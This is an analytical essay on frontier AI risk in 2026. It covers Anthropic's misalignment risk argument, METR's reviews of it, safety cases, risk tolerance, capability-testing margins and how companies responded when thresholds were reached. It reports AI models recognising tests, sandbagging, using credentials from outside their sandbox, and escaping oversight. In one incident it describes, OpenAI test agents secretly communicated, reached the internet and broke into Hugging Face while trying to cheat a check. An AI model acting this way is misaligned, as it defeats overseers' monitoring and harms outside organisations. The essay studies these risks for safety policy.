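Anthropic made that disclosure in its 186-page second risk report, which covers its models as of 15 July. In these reports, Anthropic assesses the overall level of risk by considering the models' abilities, the possible routes to disaster and the safeguards, whereas the "system cards" it publishes with each new model describe test results.

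The August report covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's argument about misalignment is the most formal of these, as the online explainer *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out. It addresses the risk that a model with access to important systems, especially inside Anthropic, might act against its developers' intentions and make a later catastrophe more likely. The argument focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful and that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

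Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight claims:

| Anthropic's claim | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Disposition |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Disposition |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Disposition |
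| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Completeness |
| The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Separate threat |

Covert capabilities are the skills a model would need to do harm unnoticed. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic examined whether an earlier model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively.

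The claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment is the hardest to support, because Anthropic has to show the absence of something it hasn't found. It uses four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and the tests in its alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its examination of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". None of the four alone makes it "very unlikely", so the claim depends on combining them.

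That is reasonable if the lines of evidence can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment, and the alignment assessment misses it a quarter of the time but never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 6 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.85). But if a misaligned model could recognise the tests and pass them nine times out of ten, a clean result would only lower the chance to about 18 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.98). Earlier models might have passed their tests in the same way, and then Anthropic's experience with them would be weaker evidence too.

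As safeguards, Anthropic relies on secure storage of model weights, closed environments for the models to work in, reviews of the code they write, and automated monitoring. Much of the monitoring happens after the fact, which may be soon enough to remove a flaw a model has planted in software but is too late to prevent an irreversible act. Anthropic therefore assesses irreversible threats separately, along with "diffuse sandbagging", where a model does slightly poor work across many tasks. It is least confident in its safeguards against pervasive, undetected misalignment, where it would need them most.

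Some of Anthropic's lapses weaken these claims. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed, including one in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed the models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write what scores well instead of what drives its behaviour.

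Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low", one step worse than the February rating of "very low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly have supported "very low". If so, choosing between the ratings was partly a matter of judgement.

### METR's review and the next rating

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

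This is partly because they found the other evidence weak. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so they had little reason to rely on the models' disposition. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a company's methods would produce a "low" rating even when the risk was moderate, that rating is very weak evidence that the risk is low. METR could agree with the rating only because it had its own reasons to think the models weren't capable enough to pose a higher risk.

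The review was "relatively lightweight". METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that embedded evaluators are meant to have, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same throughout.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, rated the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and experience with earlier models. In March, METR (2026) found problems with the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about a newer model, Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment results.

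Anthropic responded to that worry in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, where it argued that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. A more reliable model is therefore more dangerous, and the evidence about its disposition is also less trustworthy.

For automated research too, it is getting harder to argue that risk is low because models lack the necessary abilities. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported a "very low" rating for this risk. By August, the newest models scored too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks for the tests to show what they couldn't do. METR then got much greater access, including to extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"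 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" again that month, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. This is evidence of a better disposition, and a large improvement in about four months. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The tests can't show how much of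 the improvement would remain if the model didn't suspect a test.

### What a safety case would have to contain

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Older industries have used safety cases for decades. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit one to a regulator.

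For an AI agent that writes code inside a frontier developer, a full safety case would need at least these parts:

- **The system and its setting:** which model it is, which computers and data it can reach, and who supervises it.
- **The limit:** which harm the developer means, and how likely that harm may be.
- **The routes to harm:** every plausible way the agent could cause it, such as stealing its own weights or planting a flaw in its successor.
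- **The evidence:** why each route is closed, and how strong the reasons are.
- **The doubts:** what could make the argument wrong, including evidence that the model itself has influenced.
- **The expiry conditions:** which changes, such as a more capable model or wider access, would make the argument invalid.

Anthropic's risk reports cover many of these things, but the company's policy sets no numerical limit on the risk that remains. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

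OpenAI adopted guidelines in September 2026 that call for a safety case before frontier training continues. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Reviewing each stage makes sense because the setting changes. An argument that a model can't escape from a closed training environment is little help in predicting what the model might do with access to the company's email.

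A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because nobody can test a finished model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from forecasts, tests of partly trained versions, and the strength of the containment. If the forecasts are poor, the argument depends mostly on the containment, which has to hold against a model more capable than any the developer has tested.

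Anthropic admits that its own arguments have serious gaps. In the August report, it lists four ways in which the one about misalignment could fail:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

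Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic wants to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests of behaviour, such as those based on monitoring models in use. But Kumari also reports that the company concedes models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, so monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for sabotage risk, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

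These admissions make the report more credible as a description of what Anthropic knows. They also mean it falls well short of the safety case for an oil platform, where engineers can inspect the valves and know roughly how often valves fail.

### How low is low enough?

A risk that looks small for one company in one year can become large over time. If each company has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among n companies over t years is:

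1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

This assumes that the risks are independent and stay the same.

| Yearly risk per company | One company, ten years | Five companies, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.6 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.05 percent |

If five companies each run a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe per year, which many people would call low, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is nearly 5 percent. To keep that total below 1 percent, each company would have to keep its annual risk under about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000.

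The risk is also unlikely to stay the same while models improve. If each company's annual risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year, five companies together create about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe over five years, compared with 2.5 percent if the risk stays constant. A company's risk report doesn't measure this total, because it covers only that company's models over a few months. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it covered only one month.

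Regulators in other industries set much lower limits. American and European aviation regulators want each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", meaning around one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. Regulators also have to consider the combined risk from many reactors, since 400 reactors that only just met the benchmark for core damage would have one such accident every 25 years on average.

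If AI companies had to meet the limit for radioactive releases, the last row of the table would apply to them. Even that limit might be too lenient, because the worst AI catastrophe would kill far more people than a reactor accident.

Nobody could show from experience alone that an AI company meets such a limit. By a common statistical rule, it takes about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000. Nuclear reactors haven't run that long either, even combined, so engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails and calculate how the failures could combine. The eight claims in Anthropic's report have a similar structure, but there are no failure statistics for hidden misalignment.

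Instead of applying a limit of this kind, a company can judge whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's policy uses this approach, which is closer to Carlsmith's arithmetic. On his figures, a year's delay isn't worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. The choice of standard can matter more than any of a company's test results. By this reasoning, a company with a yearly risk of 0.05 percent could defend going ahead, even though that risk is 50 times the nuclear limit for a large release.

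### Who sets the tolerance

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge its safety arguments, so in practice they also decide how much risk the company will accept. They have the best access to the evidence, and no public body has yet settled on a method for judging such arguments.

Amodei defends the policy's flexibility as necessary. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he cites safety decisions that lost the company business, including its strict biology filters, and says he wants "zero tolerance" for the threat of bioweapons. The risk can't be zero for a model that people can use, so someone still has to choose how many dangerous requests the filters may miss and how many harmless ones they may block.

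Mowshowitz objects that when a company can change its policy at any time and asks only for a "strong argument", "the central principle is trust". He also argues that if keeping risk low requires what Anthropic recommends for the industry, its own weaker promises are presumably not enough.

The people who bear the risk have had no say in the decision. Christiano gives a 1 percent chance of extinction as an example of a risk that people could reasonably object to. That is far above anything a nuclear regulator would allow, and nuclear operators don't get to choose their own limits.

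Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards organisations could review the arguments under voluntary schemes until governments take over. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to be the most lenient. Without waiting for any of this, a developer could publish the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that it would accept. It would probably struggle to prove that the risk was below that limit, but the public could at least object to the number.

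## Would rising risk be noticed in time?

A finding that risk is low goes out of date as models improve. By November, for example, Anthropic had released models that its August risk report did not cover. The case for continuing therefore also requires that developers notice rising danger early enough to act on it.

### What a failed test shows

Developers look for danger mainly with capability evaluations that are easier than the real task. Karnofsky suggests deriving these from a limit eval, the hardest relevant test anyone could run, by asking which abilities a model would need to pass it. Each ability can then be measured with a test that is easier to run. For example, a model that can't work out why a laboratory experiment failed probably can't coach an amateur through months of failed experiments, so it is probably below the weapons threshold.

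This reasoning is sound only if the tested ability is necessary and the model did as well as it could. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", because a model may solve very hard problems and fail at some that look simple. A model could therefore fail a test of an ability that seems essential and still reach the dangerous goal in another way.

### Where the tests go wrong

Testers can miss an ability if they don't try hard enough to draw it out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tests. This keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit understates what models can do. In larger simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably do even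 better with more, which a real attacker with enough money could buy.

Tests also saturate, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the test to still measure how good they are. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. The longest would take a human expert about 12 hours, so the results can't show whether the model could do a 100-hour job. Hard tests can saturate within months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test where an earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10 percent in early 2026.

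A test can also be easier or harder than the real task. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and a mistake in the router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company. But the network also lacked the neglected old systems that make many real networks easier to break into.

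Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Finally, a model can become more capable after the test. After publishing its first results on Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks AISI had at the time. A finished model can also improve when someone writes better prompts, gives it better tools or lets it work for longer.

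Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is getting harder to monitor what models do in use, so developers are less likely to discover later that a test result was wrong.

Most of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer has to act well before its tests show a dangerous level of ability.

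### How large the safety margin has to be

A safety margin has to cover all the growth in ability between the last reassuring test and the moment when safeguards are working. In the worst case, a model scores just below the level that triggers action. Its ability keeps growing until the next test, which does trigger, and then grows further while the company prepares its safeguards. The first score may also have been too low. The safeguards are ready in time only if:

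M > g × (T + R) + e

Here M is the safety margin, g is how fast the model's ability grows, T is the time between tests, R is the time the company needs to respond, and e is how much a test may understate the model's ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one general score, can illustrate this. The index does not measure danger, and nobody knows at what score a model could help make a weapon. It isn't a complete measure of usefulness either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

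According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company tests every three months and takes two months to respond, ability can grow for up to five months before the response is complete. The margin then has to be at least 14 × 5/12, or about 6 points. Epoch's estimates for recent record-setting models are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which raises the required margin to about 9 points.

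| Growth per year | Time between tests | Response time | Allowance for error | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 3 months | 2 months | None | 5.8 points |
| 14 points | 3 months | 2 months | 3 points | 8.8 points |
| 14 points | 1 month | 2 months | 3 points | 6.5 points |
| 14 points | 3 months | 6 months | 3 points | 13.5 points |
| 28 points | 3 months | 2 months | 3 points | 14.7 points |

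Testing monthly instead of quarterly reduces the margin needed by 2.3 points. But a company that takes six months to respond instead of two needs 4.7 more points of margin, so frequent tests can't make up for safeguards that are far from ready.

The last row is close to what happened in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That rise of 11.5 points in five months is about twice the usual pace, though the comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates its scores. A company that had planned for 14 points a year would have had too small a margin.

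Progress also comes in steps. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in a single release. If a company had a margin of 5.8 points and its model was just below the trigger, another five-point step would leave 0.8 points of margin, or about three weeks of growth at the usual pace. Ten of the twelve increases in the record between September 2024 and June 2026 were under 3 points, but one was about 6.

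A company can make up for slow safeguards by halting all further development as soon as a test triggers. Its model then doesn't improve during the response, so R drops out of the formula. With tests every three months and an error of 3 points, the margin needed falls from 8.8 points to 6.5. This is a strong practical reason to want companies to promise to halt training as well as to build safeguards.

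But a halt doesn't remove the model that triggered the test. 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that hackers could steal that model, or it might try to escape. A halt doesn't stop rivals either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2's index score within days.

Potential targets of AI-assisted hacking also need time to respond. The Decoder reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are four to five months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Once a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, hospitals, banks and software companies may have less than half a year to improve their defences before attackers can use a similar model without the original developer's safeguards.

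### Does danger grow gradually or in jumps?

The formula is most useful if the developer can predict the rate of growth. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that rate for hacking. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

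When ability grows by doubling, the safety margin has to be a multiple of current ability. Over five months, the length of the tasks a model can handle grows about 1.5-fold if it doubles every eight months, and about 2.1-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A company that chose its margin in November using AISI's estimate would have had to enlarge it three months later, although its own tests and safeguards had not changed.

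The Zero Energy cybersecurity test was a bigger surprise. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. Earlier tests had contained a planted way in, but this one did not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted.

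Another test of two of the same models shows a less abrupt change. Irregular, a security company, gave them 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

Both results can be right, because a long attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Take an attack with 32 steps, the number in one of AISI's earlier simulations. If a model has the same independent chance of completing each step and can't retry, its chance of completing the whole attack is that number raised to the power of 32:

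| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 percent |
| 99 percent | 72 percent |

A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry. Developers can get earlier warning by recording how many steps a model completes, as AISI did in that simulation, instead of only whether it finishes. But the damage comes from completed attacks, so the danger can still rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves gradually.

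In biology, the warnings came earlier and have been harder to interpret. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching its High threshold for biology and described the extra safeguards it was preparing. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 protections the month before, and even a large trial did not settle how much its model helped. The growth looks gradual, perhaps partly because laboratory trials are slow and rare. Researchers who run a trial only once a year or so can't tell a sudden jump from a steady rise.

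Recent figures show AI doing a very fast-growing share of the work in AI research. The business news site Inc. Russia gives them in an article on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher oversaw AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

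Growth in this ability is especially important because it can speed up growth in all the others. If AI research doubles g between two tests, a margin that was sufficient at the first may be too small by the second. The letter also lists reasons progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data. AISI's leaders don't claim to know when or by how much progress will accelerate.

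Some forecasters have become much more worried. Christiano, who argued in 2023 that continuing was defensible, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #194*. He and others changed their forecasts after METR published a report in November on how fast AI research was accelerating. Mowshowitz thinks the risk is real but the revisions went too far. A company now has to choose its margin while experts disagree widely about the rate of growth.

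### When a company can only say that it cannot rule danger out

A company could wait for proof that a model has passed a threshold, or act once it can no longer show that the model hasn't. Developers have moved towards acting without proof, as Anthropic did over biological weapons risk in May 2025. In August 2026, after a few days of test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

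They changed mainly because models now pass the easy tests, and the harder ones that could settle the question are slow or dangerous. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. Proving that a model can do this could take months of work on realistic copies of such systems. Waiting for that proof lengthens the response time in the timing formula.

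Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Acting on doubt catches more dangerous models but causes more false alarms. Imagine 100 models whose abilities are uncertain, of which 20 are really past the threshold. With invented figures for how well each rule works, the results might be:

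| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act when tests prove danger | 12 | 8 | 4 | 25% |
| Act when tests cannot rule it out | 19 | 1 | 32 | 63% |

The cautious rule misses one dangerous model instead of eight, but most of its alarms are false. The false alarms are acceptable if each alarm leads to tighter security and better filters. If every alarm meant a long halt, people inside the company would soon press to change the rule.

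There are too few real cases to estimate the rate of false alarms. The alarm about Astra was correct. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified the model as Critical in September, after experts saw it find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working attacks on them. Anthropic's alarm about weapons advice had no clear outcome.

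The cautious rule also gives less information once it has triggered. A company that can't rule out a dangerous ability in one model usually can't rule it out in stronger successors either, so the rule triggers for each of them, whether the danger has stayed about the same or grown tenfold. The company then needs a higher threshold with its own tests and safeguards, which OpenAI and Anthropic had left unfinished for their highest levels.

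### Warnings from real use

People who are more optimistic about detection reply that, besides testing their models, developers can watch how people use them, investigate incidents and release each model in stages. OpenAI made a similar argument about alignment in December 2026. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, the company combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. It considers the combination more convincing than any one method. This is reasonable, since millions of users will try things that no tester thought of.

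The reply works best for hacking. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations, according to AI companies' security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues. Attacks vary in size, so small ones can reveal a new ability before anyone uses it for a very large one. But incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face reveal an ability only after a model has it.

Real use gives much less warning about biological weapons. Very few people would try to make one, and the first success could be the catastrophe. A staged release does little to find them. If one user in 100,000 would try, there is a 90 percent chance that a first group of 10,000 users contains nobody who would. In practice that chance is probably higher, because companies usually choose early users they trust. A staged release is better at revealing what a model can do, since early users may well discover that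 it is better at biology than its tests suggested.

For automated AI research, real use may give better warning than any test, because a developer can directly measure how much of its own research AI is doing. This kind of measurement revealed the rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent, without relying on an artificial task that a model could saturate. But the company's own staff see the warning first. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments and independent researchers could learn about a dangerous rise long after it began.

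## What companies did when a threshold was reached

Since early 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to respond several times to signs that a model was or might be dangerous. Their responses are the best evidence on the third claim in the case for continuing, which is that a developer will act in time once it notices danger and stop if necessary. The companies had written rules for some of these cases and had to improvise in others.

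### Biology in 2025

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. Under the company's scaling policy, a model with that ability needed ASL-3 safeguards or, until they were ready, a temporary measure such as delaying the release.

Amodei postponed the release, although rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to postpone painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The delay was short, but Anthropic accepted it under commercial pressure because of a danger its policy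 had described in advance.

Three months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger for its newest model, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, as its policy required. The policy called for a pause only if the safeguards were missing, and Anthropic kept selling the model. Complying mainly took staff time. The company's own leaders decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI also followed a written procedure that year. Under its framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it would strengthen its safeguards and security, expand its testing and work with outside experts. The framework did not require a pause at that level, and OpenAI's leaders judged whether the safeguards were adequate for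 release.

More than a year later, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology out of caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of how well the model can solve laboratory problems. Astra passed the preset warning level on three of them, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. It adds that laboratory trials could still change its conclusion. OpenAI can stay cautious for so long because it can reuse most of its safeguards from one model to the next.

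### The restricted release of Mythos

In early 2026, Anthropic had less written guidance when its Mythos model turned out to be extremely good at hacking. The company's August risk report covered weapons, automated research and misalignment, but did not separately assess cyberattacks by users. Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted Mythos on its own judgement, without a threshold that required it.

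Anthropic gave the strongest version of Mythos only to selected organisations. On 9 June, according to The Next Web, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This was about three months after Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do. Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the company did the same on 1 September, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and reserving Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations.

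Anthropic must have lost some sales in the spring. But Claude Fable 5 led every major benchmark when it came out, so the company did not lose its place at the frontier by holding back the unfiltered version. A company therefore loses much less from a restricted release than from a halt. But a restricted release leaves some dangers in place, because someone could still steal the model and the company can keep building stronger ones. Anthropic alone decided which organisations to trust and when the filters were good enough for the public.

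### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. The company's framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task. Using these versions also makes the tests more dangerous.

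OpenAI meant the AI agents in these tests to work separately and without internet access. But they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

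Many of the agents were working on impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents were trying to fool an automated check that OpenAI had never put in place, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

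OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. They repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents soon built a new board.

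The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, because of what the agents were doing inside OpenAI. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

OpenAI's response was much larger than anything it had done over biology. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and suspended research runs in which frontier models could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It reports great cost and delays to its research, but gives no total.

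No capability threshold triggered these measures. Under its framework, OpenAI should review safeguards that are not working as expected, but it does not have to stop training. The framework did require protections against misaligned behaviour before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests, had that rating, but the framework does not specify whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts as deployment. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

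### What METR investigated

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave a lot of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

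The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI and the company's plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

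A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the online version of the report, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, partly because it includes details that embarrass OpenAI. The adequacy of OpenAI's response was outside the report's scope, so the report provides no evidence for it. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one.

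Other companies had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Those by Google's models happened in May, and Google disclosed them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

### Astra, from first warning to release

Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. It did so well in a few days of internal tests that OpenAI decided on 6 August it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company announced this the next day. Under its framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

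OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

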